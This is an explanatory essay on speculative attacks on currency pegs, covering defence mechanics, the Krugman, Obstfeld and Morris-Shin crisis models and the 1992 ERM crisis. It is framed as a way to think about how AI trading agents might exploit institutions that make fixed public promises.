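# Speculative attacks on currency pegs as a model for how AI agents could exploit institutions

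## What a currency peg is and how traders attack one

A currency peg is a government's promise to keep its currency at a fixed price in another currency, or within a band around that price. In a speculative attack, traders sell a pegged currency in large amounts because they expect the peg to fail and plan to buy the currency back for less afterwards. Such attacks drove sterling out of Europe's system of linked currencies in 1992 and ended Thailand's peg in 1997, although both governments had insisted that they would keep their pegs. The traders mostly sold the currency at the price on offer, which the pegs allowed anyone to do.

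Courts, tax authorities and the writers of financial contracts in software also publish terms on which they will accept claims. What AI agents could do to institutions built on such promises depends on how traders found and broke currency promises that governments meant to keep, and on how many elements of those attacks exist elsewhere.

### Why countries peg

Countries peg mostly to keep prices stable. A central bank with a poor record on inflation can gain credibility by tying its currency to the dollar or the euro, whose central banks have stronger reputations. *How to Operationalize an Exchange Rate Peg* (Hiraki and Rhouzlane, 2026), a guide from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explains that a peg steadies import prices, gives people who set wages a visible number to plan around, and requires the government to keep its budget and banks in order if the peg is to last. A fixed rate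 also makes foreign trade cheaper, which the IMF considers especially attractive for small economies that depend on trade. In the IMF's 2024 survey, 81 economies anchored their currencies to an exchange rate, 38 of them to the dollar and 25 to the euro.

Pegs differ in how much they let a currency move. Denmark keeps the krone within 2.25% of a central rate against the euro. Hong Kong sets its dollar at 7.80 to the US dollar and lets it move only between 7.75 and 7.85. Argentina and Turkey run crawling pegs, which let the currency weaken but limit how fast. The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *Just Allow the Turkish Lira to Devalue*, expects Argentina's peg to end in an explosive devaluation and calls the lira substantially overvalued.

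To keep this promise day to day, the central bank offers to buy and sell foreign currency at the official rate whenever commercial banks ask and, as Hiraki and Rhouzlane put it, "in unlimited amounts". The commercial banks therefore decide how much the central bank trades.

### How a central bank defends a peg

A central bank can hold its currency down fairly easily, because it does this by selling its own money and can create more of it. To hold the currency up, it has to buy its own money with foreign money, which it can't create. It keeps a stock of foreign money for this purpose, called reserves, which shrinks whenever someone sells it pesos, for example, in exchange for dollars. The San Francisco Fed's *Models of Currency Speculation* says the defence can last only as long as the reserves do. A government can stretch them by borrowing abroad or selling other assets. Brooks's *Right versus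 Wrong in Emerging Markets* (2026) reports that Turkey's central bank sold and swapped 50 tons of gold in early 2026 to support the lira.

The other main tool is the interest rate. A higher rate encourages people to keep their savings in the currency and makes it more expensive to borrow the currency to sell it. When a central bank buys its own currency, interest rates also rise, because the purchase takes money out of circulation and makes it scarcer. A currency board, the kind of peg Hong Kong runs, has to let this happen because it issues local money only against foreign reserves. Most other central banks prefer to choose their own interest rate, so they put the money back, for instance by buying government bonds. Economists call this sterilised intervention. It spares domestic borrowers the higher rates, but it also removes the pressure that would have slowed the selling, so the bank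 has only its reserves to defend the peg.

The room for choosing an interest rate is small in any case. When investors trust a peg and can move money freely, the domestic interest rate has to satisfy

domestic rate = anchor country's rate + risk premium,

where the risk premium is the extra return that investors want for holding assets in the smaller country. Suppose dollar deposits pay 4% and the premium is 1%. The pegging country then needs a rate of about 5%. If it is in recession and sets 2% instead, savers move into dollars, and the central bank has to supply those dollars at the fixed price until it raises the rate or runs out. Once investors begin to expect a devaluation, the expected fall joins the right-hand side of the equation and the required rate goes up again, often at the moment when the economy can least bear it.

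Under the "impossible trinity", or trilemma, a country can have any two of free capital flows, a fixed exchange rate and an interest rate set for its own needs, but not all three. Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor (2004), in *The Trilemma in History*, compared interest rates across countries over more than 130 years and found that the constraint largely held. A central bank has some freedom to set its own rate if the exchange rate can move within a band or if investors react slowly to differences in interest rates, but neither helps for long when the gap in interest rates is large and lasting.

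A government under attack can usually save its peg by raising interest rates far enough, if it is willing to accept the damage. The IMF's *Capital Flow Sustainability and Speculative Currency Attacks* (1997) explains that higher short-term rates spread quickly to the rest of the economy, which makes them hard to sustain where banks or companies are already weak. In the model in *Interest Rate Defenses of Currency Pegs*, an IMF working paper, the defence can always succeed, but it does great harm to the country's own residents. Obstfeld and Rogoff (1995), in *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates*, write that the authorities in rich countries "easily have the resources" to beat almost any private attack. But if markets doubt that the authorities will use those resources, the defence becomes more expensive.

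Events in 1997 fit this account fairly well. The IMF noted that the countries attacked that year still had substantial reserves, and inferred that the pain of high interest rates had influenced their decisions more than the level of reserves had. Thailand fits less well, because its central bank had also committed to deliver large amounts of dollars later. In the Czech Republic, overnight interest rates reached 200% on 22 May, and the authorities gave up the koruna's band four days later.

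That decade's crises made many economists doubt that pegs could last. Bleaney and a co-author (2017) later disputed this, attributing the frequent changes of parity in the late twentieth century to the inflation of the time rather than to any permanent effect of global finance. Many pegs have survived. Attackers look for a peg whose defence would require greater sacrifices than its government is willing to make.

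### An attack, step by step

Suppose a country pegs its peso at 25 to the dollar, the rate in a 1997 IMF example. A trader who owns no pesos but expects a devaluation can bet on it by borrowing 2,500 pesos for a month and changing them into $100 at the official rate. When the loan is due, the trader buys 2,500 pesos to repay it. If the peso has fallen by then, those pesos cost less than $100, and the trader keeps the difference.

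Large traders more often use a forward sale. The trader signs a contract to deliver 2,500 pesos to a bank in a month at a price fixed today, and needs no pesos until then. Selling borrowed pesos and selling pesos forward both create a short position, which profits if the price falls.

A forward sale affects the central bank almost at once, even though only the trader and a bank are parties to it. The bank does not want to hold pesos that may lose value, so it immediately sells 2,500 pesos on the spot market, where payment takes place in two days. It won't receive the trader's pesos for a month, so it covers the gap with a swap. In two days it exchanges $100 for 2,500 pesos, and a month later it reverses the exchange. Each of the bank's payments is now matched by a receipt, but its spot sale has put 2,500 pesos on a market where the central bank has promised to support the price.

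Someone must also lend the trader those pesos for the month. In a crisis few private lenders want to, and the IMF traced the pesos back to the central bank, which supplies them through its ordinary lending to commercial banks. A central bank that raises its interest rate but keeps lending is therefore partly financing the attack on its own peg.

### The one-way bet

Peso interest rates are higher than dollar rates, so the bank offers slightly less than the official price for pesos delivered in a month, say $99.50 for the 2,500. In this example, the peso falls by 15.5% if the peg breaks.

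| | Peg holds | Peg breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Trader receives from the bank | $99.50 | $99.50 |
| Trader pays for 2,500 pesos | $100.00 | $84.50 |
| Result | loses $0.50 | gains $15.00 |

On a $100 position the trader risks 0.5% to make 15%. If *p* is the chance that the peg breaks within the month, the bet breaks even when

15 × *p* = 0.5 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.5 / 15.5, or about 3.2%.

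A trader who is 96% sure that the peg will survive the month still makes money on average by selling the currency. Someone who renews the position every month comes out ahead if the peg breaks within the first thirty months. Borrowing increases both the losses and the gains. The IMF reported that hedge funds and similar investors made some trades worth five to ten times their own capital. At ten times, the fund loses 5% of its capital each month the peg holds and gains 150% if it breaks.

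This is what traders mean by a one-way bet, a position with a small possible loss and a large possible gain. Most short sales are riskier. Someone who sells borrowed shares can lose heavily if the price rises, whereas a peg keeps the currency from rising much. The IMF observed that the more rigid the exchange rate, the smaller the risk in betting against it. For example, a trader who sells Hong Kong dollars at the weak edge of the band can lose only about 1.3% on the exchange rate while the band holds, compared with about 4.6% for the same trade in Danish kroner, whose band is wider.

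The standard advice to central banks is that a narrow band, backed by enough reserves, makes a peg more credible. A narrow band does make a break less likely for as long as people believe in it, but it also makes betting against the peg very cheap once they stop. Raising interest rates makes the bet more expensive (at 5% a month, the same fall in the peso would have to be about 32% likely for the bet to break even), but it also hurts borrowers at home.

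### Why attackers do better together

So far *p* has been a number the trader guesses, but in a real attack it depends on what other traders do. Suppose the government will give up once it has spent $10 billion of reserves. A fund that sells $100 million of pesos on its own uses up only 1% of that amount and will probably lose its $500,000. If a hundred such funds sell in the same month, the peg breaks and each of them makes $15 million.

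Morris and Shin (1998) model this formally in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*. In their model, the government keeps the peg as long as the peg's value to it exceeds the cost of defending it. That cost rises with the share of traders who attack and falls when the fundamentals, the economic conditions that determine how well a country can defend its peg, are stronger. Selling therefore pays more when others sell too, which economists call strategic complementarity. This can make an attack self-fulfilling, so that the peg falls only because enough traders expected it to. In *Currency Crises*, by Krugman, Rogoff and colleagues, Krugman describes this circularity in Thailand, where massive speculation forced the devaluation and the speculators were selling because they expected one.

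Four features of a peg make these attacks possible. First, a peg is a public promise on fixed terms, so anyone can work out beforehand what a claim will pay. Second, the authorities have limited means of defending it. Third, they hurt themselves by using those means. Fourth, attackers gain by acting together, whether or not they have agreed to.

Any institution that publicly promises to accept claims on fixed terms has the first feature, a standing offer. Examples include a court that must hear every properly filed case and a tax authority that grants a relief to anyone who meets its written conditions. These institutions may lack the other features. A taxpayer who claims a relief usually gains the same amount however many others claim it. A crowd of claimants may then drain the budget without making any single claim more profitable, so the process would lack the feedback that brings down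 a peg.

### Two kinds of AI agent

Two kinds of program could play the trader's part. A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error. It keeps an estimate of each action's reward and updates it after every attempt. An LLM agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that pursues a goal using tools such as a web browser or a program it has written. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) note in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, is already common in algorithmic trading. Language models have so far entered finance mainly as advisers to retail investors, but Anand and colleagues expect systems that carry out tasks on their own to spread soon.

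A Q-learning agent would have few chances to learn how to attack a peg, because it needs many rounds of wins and losses and real pegs seldom break. An LLM agent can start from the published rules. Anand and colleagues tested both kinds of agent as investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund. They extend their findings to currency attacks because investors there also have to weigh the fundamentals against what everyone else is about to do.

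## Three economic models of why pegs break

In the peso example, the trader had to guess the chance *p* that the peg would break. Economists have tried to replace that guess with a theory. In the oldest of their three main models, a central bank is running out of reserves, and traders can calculate when to take what is left. In the second, the government could hold its peg but may decide not to. In the third, each trader has slightly different information.

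### Running out of reserves

The oldest model grew out of a theory about gold. In 1978 Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson studied a government that fixes the gold price by selling from its own stockpile. *The Logic of Currency Crises* (Obstfeld, 1994) retraces the argument. Gold pays no interest, so while its price is fixed, investors prefer to sell their gold to the government and buy bonds. Industry then gets all its gold from the stockpile, which shrinks every year. Traders can work out what gold would sell for if the public owned the remaining stockpile and the government no longer fixed the price. At first this price is below the official one, so anyone who bought up the stockpile would lose money. The price rises as the stockpile shrinks, and when it reaches the official price, traders buy all the remaining gold.

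Krugman's *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979) applied the same reasoning to a central bank's reserves. In 1984, Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified his model enough to derive the date of the attack in a few lines of algebra.

Suppose the government covers its budget deficit by borrowing from the central bank, which creates new money to lend to it. The stock of these loans, called domestic credit (D), grows by a fixed amount μ each year. With reserves R, the money supply is

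M = D + R.

People hold less money when interest rates are high, because cash earns nothing. Let S be the price of one unit of foreign currency, and suppose that domestic prices move in line with it. People then want to hold

M = β × S − a₁ × (yearly rise in S).

Here β is the amount of money people want when S is 1 and nobody expects it to change. The number a₁ measures how much they cut their holdings when they expect the currency to fall, since that expectation raises domestic interest rates.

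In this example, the peg is S = 1, with β = 100, a₁ = 200, μ = 10 and starting reserves R₀ = 50. While the peg holds, people want to hold 100 units of money, so domestic credit starts at 50. Every year the central bank lends the government another 10. Nobody wants to hold the extra money, so people exchange it for foreign currency and the reserves fall by 10. At that pace the reserves would last R₀/μ = 5 years.

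Traders will not wait that long. They compare the peg with the shadow exchange rate, which is the rate at which the currency would trade if the reserves were already gone and the central bank had let it float. Without reserves, the money supply consists only of domestic credit. Credit grows by μ a year, so S rises by μ/β a year, and the equation for money becomes

D = β × S − a₁ × μ/β, which gives S = D/β + a₁ × μ/β².

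At the start this is 50/100 + 200 × 10/10,000 = 0.70. It then rises by 0.10 a year.

| Year | Reserves if nobody has attacked | Shadow exchange rate | Result of buying the reserves at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.70 | 30% loss |
| 2 | 30 | 0.90 | 10% loss |
| 3 | 20 | 1.00 | no gain or loss |
| 4 | 10 | 1.10 | 10% gain |

In year four, buyers could make 10% in an instant. Each of them would want to buy a little before the others, and this competition pulls the attack back to the moment when the shadow rate reaches the peg. Credit at that date, T, is β − R₀ + μT. Putting this into the formula for the shadow rate and setting the result equal to 1 gives

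T = R₀/μ − a₁/β = 5 − 2 = 3 years.

After three years 20 units of reserves are left, and traders buy them all at once. They buy 20 units because a floating currency would lose 10% a year at first, so interest rates jump by ten percentage points and people want to hold 200 × 0.10 = 20 units less money. They exchange that money for the remaining reserves. No bad news sets off the attack, and the day before it the central bank still has enough reserves for two more years.

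An attacker in this model needs two published numbers, the reserves and the growth of domestic credit. Larger reserves only delay the attack. Another 20 units would postpone it by two years, and traders would still take the last 20. Credit growth matters more, because doubling it to 20 a year would bring the attack after six months and increase the loss to 40 units. This matches the rule in Macmillan's international economics textbook that faster credit growth brings an earlier collapse and a larger loss. The peg becomes safe only if the government stops paying its bills with new money.

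The model assumes that the central bank does not sterilise its intervention, but Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995), in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, point out that central banks under attack usually do. In the example, sterilisation would keep the money supply at 100 after an attack, which makes the shadow rate 1.20 from the first day. Traders would attack immediately, so under the model a central bank that sterilises could never run a peg, yet such banks have run them for years. Flood and colleagues concluded that the standard model could not explain then-recent attacks such as the one on the Mexican peso in December 1994, and they built another in which investors do not treat domestic and foreign bonds as interchangeable.

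Obstfeld objected more broadly that rich countries can add to their reserves during an attack, so the size of those reserves no longer determines when they abandon the peg. In Krugman's model, the government also keeps creating credit at the same pace whatever happens in the market, but real governments respond to an attack, and traders try to predict how.

### A government that can choose

*Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Obstfeld, 1986) showed that a peg with no underlying problem could break if traders expected an attack to change the government's policy. Obstfeld's 1994 paper added a model of the government's decision. The government compares the harm from holding its peg with the harm from leaving, which includes embarrassment and lost credibility. An attack increases the harm from holding. The numbers below are invented but follow the structure of his models.

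| Cost to the government | Nobody attacks | Everyone attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the peg | 3 | 8 |
| Leave the peg | 5 | 5 |

If nobody attacks, the government keeps the peg, because 3 is less than 5, and the traders who stayed out were right. If everyone attacks, keeping the peg costs 8, so the government abandons it, and the traders who sold were right. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own action. The economy, the reserves and the government's preferences are the same in both, and only the traders' expectations differ.

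Obstfeld worked out two ways in which expecting a devaluation makes a peg harder to maintain, one through public debt and the other through wages. A government with a lot of short-term debt has to keep borrowing to repay old loans. Lenders who expect a devaluation demand higher interest, so the debt grows, and the government is more tempted to devalue to shrink the debt's real value. Unions that expect a devaluation ask for higher pay to make up for more expensive imports. If the government then keeps the peg, the country's goods are overpriced and people lose their jobs.

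In his numerical example of the wage model, unions that mostly trust the peg settle for moderate raises, and the government devalues only after a fairly bad shock, which happens in about a third of periods. If the unions distrust the peg, the government devalues in about nine periods out of ten, even though the range of shocks is the same.

A self-fulfilling attack is possible only if holding the peg costs less than 5 without an attack and more than 5 under a full one. If holding cost more than 5 with no attack, the government would leave anyway. If it cost less than 5 even under full attack, traders could not force the government out. High unemployment, heavy debt or a weaker political commitment can move a country into the range where an attack could succeed. *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld 1995) makes the general point that the scope for several equilibria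 depends on how much speculation hurts the government.

An attacker would therefore study the government more than its reserves. Useful signs are debt that must soon be renewed, banks that could not survive high interest rates, and politicians losing support over unemployment. The attacker also needs some reason to think that others will sell at the same time.

The defender can try to bring the 8 below 5. Long-term debt helps, because a rise in interest rates then affects only a small part of it immediately. Borrowing in foreign currency can also help, since lenders who will be repaid in marks or dollars have less reason to fear a devaluation. But in Obstfeld's debt model, a small amount of foreign-currency debt can make things worse. The government still has a reason to devalue, and with less debt in its own currency, it has to devalue further to get the same relief. The defender can also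 make leaving the peg more damaging, for example by staking the government's reputation on it. That works as long as the peg survives, but increases the damage if it fails.

Angeletos's MIT lecture notes, *Crises and Multiple Equilibria* (2013), trace these crises to a government that cannot commit in advance and many small speculators who have to coordinate. The theory does not explain how they coordinate. Economists often attribute it to a "sunspot," an event with no real importance that traders happen to treat as a signal. Obstfeld acknowledged that nobody had a convincing account of how or when traders settle on one set of expectations.

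### When traders know slightly different things

Morris and Shin argued that the two equilibria result from an unrealistic assumption. In models such as Obstfeld's, the fundamentals are common knowledge, which means that all traders see them, know that the others see them, know that the others know this, and so on. This lets traders switch together from leaving the peg alone to attacking it. Real traders have their own sources and read them a little differently, so even if all of them know that a peg is sound, they may not know that the others know it.

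Their result is easiest to see in a simplified version of the model. Let θ be the share of traders who must sell to break the peg, so that a stronger peg has a higher θ. The peg falls without an attack if θ is zero or below, and it survives even when everyone sells if θ is above 1. If θ is between these two ranges and is common knowledge, there are two equilibria, as before.

Each trader now has a separate estimate of θ with a small error. A trader whose estimate is just above zero knows that many others have estimates below zero and will certainly sell, so this trader sells too. A trader with a slightly higher estimate expects this and also sells, and the same reasoning continues upwards through higher estimates. Similar reasoning runs downwards from the highest estimates, where traders who think the peg is unbreakable stay out and so discourage those with slightly lower estimates from selling.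 The two chains of reasoning meet at a single attack threshold, θ*.

The threshold depends on what an attack costs and what it pays. Suppose selling costs t whether or not the peg breaks, and brings in g if it does. Consider a trader whose estimate is exactly at the point where traders switch from waiting to selling. The others sell if their estimates are lower, but this trader cannot tell whether most estimates are lower or higher. Any share of sellers from 0 to 100% is equally likely. When θ is at the threshold, the peg breaks if that share is at least θ*, which has a probability of 1 − θ*. At the switching point selling must neither gain nor lose on average, so

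g × (1 − θ*) = t, which gives θ* = 1 − t/g.

If the cost of attacking is 40% of the gain, θ* is 0.6, and traders break any peg that 60% of them or fewer can bring down. If the cost is 70% of the gain, θ* falls to 0.3.

The ratio t/g is also the break-even probability of the one-way bet. In the peso example it was about 3.2%, which puts the threshold θ* near 0.97, so traders would attack unless almost all of them were needed to break the peg. When interest rates rose to 5% a month, the break-even probability rose to 32%, which would lower the threshold to 0.68. Besides raising the cost of an attack for each trader, a higher interest rate thus protects some pegs by making traders less confident that enough others will join.

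The model also explains why attacks are sudden. Suppose traders' estimates can be wrong by up to five percentage points in either direction, and t/g is 0.4. Then nobody attacks a peg that takes 66% of traders to break, but everyone attacks one that takes 56%. A modest weakening of the fundamentals is therefore enough to move traders from no attack to a full attack, without a sunspot.

In Morris and Shin's original version, traders' gain from a successful attack varies with the country's fundamentals. Traders could force even the strongest country off its peg, but they leave it alone because its currency would fall too little to cover their costs. Morris and Shin call currencies between the strong and weak extremes "ripe for attack". Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the result to a wider class of probability distributions and found that there is still a single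 equilibrium even if traders can react to sunspots.

An attacker therefore mainly needs to know how the cost of the position compares with the currency's likely fall, and how much money other traders could commit. More speculative money lowers the share of traders needed to break a given peg. The defender can raise that share, for instance by arranging credit, or make the bet more expensive. When fundamentals are common knowledge, the effect of a higher cost is hard to judge because either equilibrium may still occur over most of the range. With private information, a higher cost t lowers the threshold by an amount the government can estimate.

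All of this concerns small traders. A trader large enough for others to watch may influence whether they attack too, and the best-known case is the 1998 attack on Hong Kong's peg.

### Public and private information

Whether a central bank can calm traders by publishing better data depends on what they already know. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, worked out the condition for a bank run, which has the same structure as a currency attack. Depositors choose whether to withdraw before the others do. Each sees a public estimate of how well the bank's investments will turn out and also has a private one.

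The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error. If the public estimate has precision α and the private ones have precision b, there is only one equilibrium as long as

α² × (α + b) / (b × (α + 2b)) ≤ 2π.

When private estimates are much more precise than the public one, the left side is close to α²/2b, so private precision has to grow with the square of public precision to keep a single equilibrium. On a scale where the range with two equilibria has a length of 1, a public estimate with a typical error of 0.32 requires private estimates with a typical error of no more than 0.31. If the public estimate's typical error falls to 0.10, the limit for private estimates falls to about 0.035.

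Public news has this effect because it tells traders about each other as well as about the fundamentals. Unlike a private report, a published figure lets a trader know what everyone else has just read, and so what they are likely to expect. If the figure is precise enough, traders all rely on it and give their own reports little weight. The fundamentals are then almost common knowledge again, and either calm or an attack can sustain itself. Morris and Shin predict that public announcements will move markets by more than their content about fundamentals justifies.

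Secrecy is not necessarily safer, because good public data can show that a peg lies outside the range in which an attack could succeed. If the peg is inside that range, the same data may help traders coordinate an attack. Better private information does not affect the number of equilibria in this way, but a central bank would probably struggle to supply it to thousands of traders without making it public.

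The theory also depends on traders making different errors. If all traders used the same AI model with the same data, and knew it, they would share one estimate, and several equilibria could return. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, tests whether Q-learning agents find the threshold in this kind of game.

### Do attacks reveal weak policy or create the crisis?

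In the model with the fixed attack date, traders only hasten a collapse that the government has already made certain, whereas in Obstfeld's model they can destroy a peg that might have lasted indefinitely. If attacks only reveal weak policy, governments should fix the policy, but if attacks create crises, there is a case for restricting the movement of capital and perhaps for punishing people who set off attacks. AI agents that are better at attacking would bring down more sound institutions only if attacks can create crises in this way.

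Krugman (1996) replied to the self-fulfilling view in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* He accepted that governments weigh costs as Obstfeld described, but denied that this alone makes the timing of attacks arbitrary. He argued that the newer models differed from the earlier ones in leaving out any steady worsening of the fundamentals.

Krugman reasons backwards from the date when the peg is certain to fall. In the earlier example, leaving costs the government 5. Suppose an attack always adds 5 to the cost of holding, which is 3 this year without an attack and rises by 1 every year. In three years holding will cost 6, and the government will leave even if nobody attacks. Traders know this, so they will sell the year before, raising the cost of holding from 5 to 10, and the government will leave then instead. But traders can foresee this too, so they will sell a year earlier still. The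 same reasoning leads back to two years ago, the first year in which an attack could succeed, when holding cost 1 without an attack and 6 with one. On Krugman's account, the peg should have fallen then.

He accepted that there is a range in which attacks succeed, but argued that countries don't stay in it long because traders attack as soon as a country enters. A successful attack is therefore not evidence for the self-fulfilling view, since it happens in his model too. Evidence for that view would have to show that the same attack could have succeeded months earlier. Morris and Shin cite estimates that suggest this was the case for European pegs, which had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years before they broke in the early 1990s, and for Mexico's, which had been vulnerable for perhaps a year.

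Krugman answered such estimates by arguing that traders cannot know how much economic damage a government will accept to defend a peg until they test it. They may attack, find that the government is determined, and withdraw until conditions get worse. Sweden defended the krona's peg with very high interest rates in September 1992 and abandoned it in November. Traders had tried and failed to break the peg in September, but an observer looking back might conclude that it could have fallen at any time that autumn.

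He conceded more about cases where fundamentals are uncertain. If conditions might either worsen or improve, traders cannot reason back from a certain collapse, so there is some room for self-fulfilling attacks. That room shrinks as conditions become more likely to worsen. He still concluded that most countries get their crises "the old-fashioned way: they earn it".

Timothy Kehoe, commenting in the same volume as Krugman's paper, found that the backward reasoning depends on how expectations hurt the government. It works if the prospect of devaluation next year raises interest rates this year. In the wage model, this year's damage comes from what unions expected for this year, so knowing that the peg will fall next year adds no pressure now, and the reasoning fails at its first step. When Kehoe combined both kinds of damage, worsening fundamentals narrowed the range of self-fulfilling attacks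 but did not eliminate it.

Obstfeld, also commenting there, rejected the idea that an attack must be either justified by fundamentals or unrelated to them. He compared a country with a bank. Some banks are so strong that no run could close them and some are sure to fail, but others have had bad luck and would recover if depositors left them alone. He added that fundamentals partly depend on earlier expectations. If people feared a devaluation last year, wages and debt are higher this year, so the worsening trend in fundamentals may result from speculation.

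Krugman and Obstfeld also had to explain why lenders had demanded so little extra interest for holding currencies that soon collapsed. Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff took this as a sign that the attacks were unlikely events set off by some sunspot. Krugman objected that if random attacks can break a peg, lenders should charge for that risk too. He suspected that markets were short-sighted, and admitted that this was a problem for both theories. Obstfeld argued that traders who cannot see a crisis a few months ahead are unlikely to carry out a long chain of backward reasoning.

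Peter Garber doubted that data could show whether traders foresee a change of policy or cause it by attacking, because models of either kind can produce the same figures. He thought officials favoured the self-fulfilling view because it let them blame speculators. He noted that in Mexico the selling had come from large Mexican banks and other insiders, who were well placed to know about the fundamentals.

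Three years later, in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (1999), Krugman wrote "I hereby capitulate." Crises in small economies such as Thailand and Russia had been followed by crises thousands of miles away, in countries with few trade or financial links to them, and he could not explain this without multiple equilibria and a spreading loss of confidence. He kept his point about backward reasoning but no longer believed that steadily worsening fundamentals were the normal case. He also proposed another kind of model, in which a currency's fall ruins companies with dollar debts and so confirms the fears that caused it.

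Krugman's change of mind is stronger evidence against his 1996 position than for sunspots. Contagion shows that attacks can spread without a matching change in each country's own policies, but not that traders pick their targets at random. *On the Fundamentals of Self-Fulfilling Speculative Attacks* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo, 2000), for example, presents a theory in which fundamentals determine whether a crisis will occur, although beliefs also play a crucial part.

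In the threshold model, a crisis can be caused by both the attack and weak fundamentals. With a threshold of 0.6, a peg that half of all traders could break falls. It would have survived if they had all stayed out, so the attack caused the crisis. But a peg that took 70% of traders to break would have survived under the same conditions, so weak fundamentals were also a cause. Morris and Shin conclude that poor fundamentals before a crisis do not prove that beliefs were unimportant, because traders are most pessimistic about what others will do when fundamentals are weak. A better test is how long the peg had been open to attack before traders acted, and what they learned just before they did.

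## The 1992–93 crisis of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism

On 16 September 1992, traders forced sterling out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), a system in which European governments pegged their currencies to one another. British and German archives now show fairly clearly how vulnerable the peg was and what traders learned just before they attacked it.

### The promise of unlimited support

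The ERM began in 1979. Each pair of currencies had a central rate and a band around it, usually 2.25% in either direction, though Britain and some other late entrants had 6%. Sterling joined in October 1990 at 2.95 German marks, with a floor of about 2.78. If it fell to that floor, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, both had to buy pounds. Under the founding agreement, quoted in *The Unstable EMS* (Eichengreen and Wyplosz, 1993), such purchases "shall be unlimited at the compulsory intervention rates". The central banks also had to lend one another whatever these purchases required, with repayment due within a few months.

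In principle, this gave every member unlimited means of defence, because the Bundesbank could always create more marks if the Bank of England, for example, ran out. But those extra marks would add to the German money supply and might push up prices, which the Bundesbank had a legal duty to keep stable.

The Bundesbank's president, Otmar Emminger, raised this problem before the system started. In a letter of 16 November 1978 to Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, translated in the Bundesbank's *EMS* (1978), Emminger assumed that the government would protect the bank if intervention threatened German price stability, either by changing the exchange rates or, if necessary, by "an at least temporary release from the duty of intervention".

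The letter stayed secret until 2008, but its substance was public long before then. In December 1978 the economics minister told the German parliament that the Bundesbank had the option not to intervene, and Emminger described the letter in memoirs published in 1986. Eichengreen and Wyplosz write that for many years people did not fully appreciate what this meant. An LLM agent that could search decades of parliamentary records and memoirs might well have found the exception and seen its importance.

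The Bundesbank had reserved a right to refuse to help currencies under attack, but this mattered little in the early years. Governments changed the central rates eleven times between 1979 and January 1987, and controls on moving money abroad gave them time to arrange each change. After that they stopped devaluing, and most had removed their controls by the middle of 1990. From then on, a currency under attack depended on the Bundesbank's help. OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023) quotes a 1985 paper in which some British officials warned that if sterling came under pressure in the ERM, intervention "would be of very limited use".

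The crisis grew out of German reunification in 1990. The German government borrowed heavily to pay for it, and the Bundesbank kept interest rates high to contain the resulting inflation. The Bundesbank asked for a rise in the mark, which would have helped, but the other members refused because it would have meant devaluing their own currencies. They therefore had to keep their interest rates close to Germany's, even where the economy was in recession. Britain had some room to cut rates at first. Lamont (2012), who was Chancellor of the Exchequer during the crisis, points out that British rates fell from 15% to 10% during membership. They could not fall much further while German rates stayed high.

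### What traders could see

By the summer of 1992, traders had reason to doubt both that governments would keep accepting recession to maintain their pegs and that the Bundesbank would keep supporting those pegs.

Governments had accepted high interest rates partly because they wanted to join the planned European currency. Under the Maastricht Treaty, a country could qualify only if its currency had stayed within its band for two years without "severe tensions". On 2 June, Danish voters rejected the treaty, which made it less certain that the European currency would be created. France set its own referendum for 20 September, and polls suggested a very close result. In a survey of European currency traders by Eichengreen and Wyplosz, 22% recalled that they had begun to expect changes in exchange rates before the Danish vote, and another 47% just after it.

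The Bundesbank's difficulty was also visible. By early September the German money supply was growing at almost 10% a year, above the bank's target ceiling of 5.5%. On 25 August a member of the bank's policymaking council suggested that exchange rates might change, and on 10 September unnamed sources in the bank suggested that sterling should be devalued.

European finance ministers and central bankers met in Bath on 4 and 5 September. Lamont pressed the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, to cut interest rates, and afterwards told reporters that Germany had promised not to raise them. Lamont also issued a statement that ERM currencies would not have to change their central rates, but the *Financial Times* noticed that Schlesinger declined to support it explicitly. *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, by Naef, adds that Schlesinger met the hedge fund manager George Soros in Basel a few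 days later. Soros left convinced that the lira and the pound would soon fall.

The lira was the first currency to fall. Germany spent more than $4 billion supporting it on 3 and 4 September, but on 12 September the German government and the Bundesbank agreed to stop, relying on Emminger's letter. Italy devalued by 7% the next day. The Bundesbank cut its interest rates slightly in return, which traders thought was too little. Even those who had never heard of the letter could now see that the promise of unlimited support did not prevent a devaluation.

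### 16 September 1992

On the evening of Tuesday 15 September, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* sent news agencies a summary of an interview with Schlesinger. He had told its reporter that a wider change of exchange rates would have been more effective than devaluing the lira alone, and he would not rule out further pressure on currencies. The story was on traders' screens by 8 pm. The Bank of England called the Bundesbank and learned that the text was "unauthorised", but Schlesinger could not deny the remarks. That night sterling traded below its floor.

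Naef reconstructs the next day from the reports of the Bank of England's dealers and a note by William Allen, who ran its intervention. Between 8:00 and 8:30 am the Bank bought £325 million of its own currency. It usually intervened in secret, but this time it bought openly to show its determination. It bought another £300 million soon afterwards, and by 9:00 it had spent over £1 billion.

The Bank normally announced interest rate rises at 9:45 am, but that morning it did not announce the rise from 10% to 12% until 11:00. Naef attributes the delay to disagreement within the government and argues that traders saw it as a sign of weakness. The selling continued. At 2:15 pm the government announced that the rate would rise to 15% the next day. This slowed the selling but did not lift sterling off its floor. At 4:00 the Bank told other central banks that Britain was leaving the ERM temporarily,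 and at 7:30 Lamont told the public. The government cancelled the rise to 15%.

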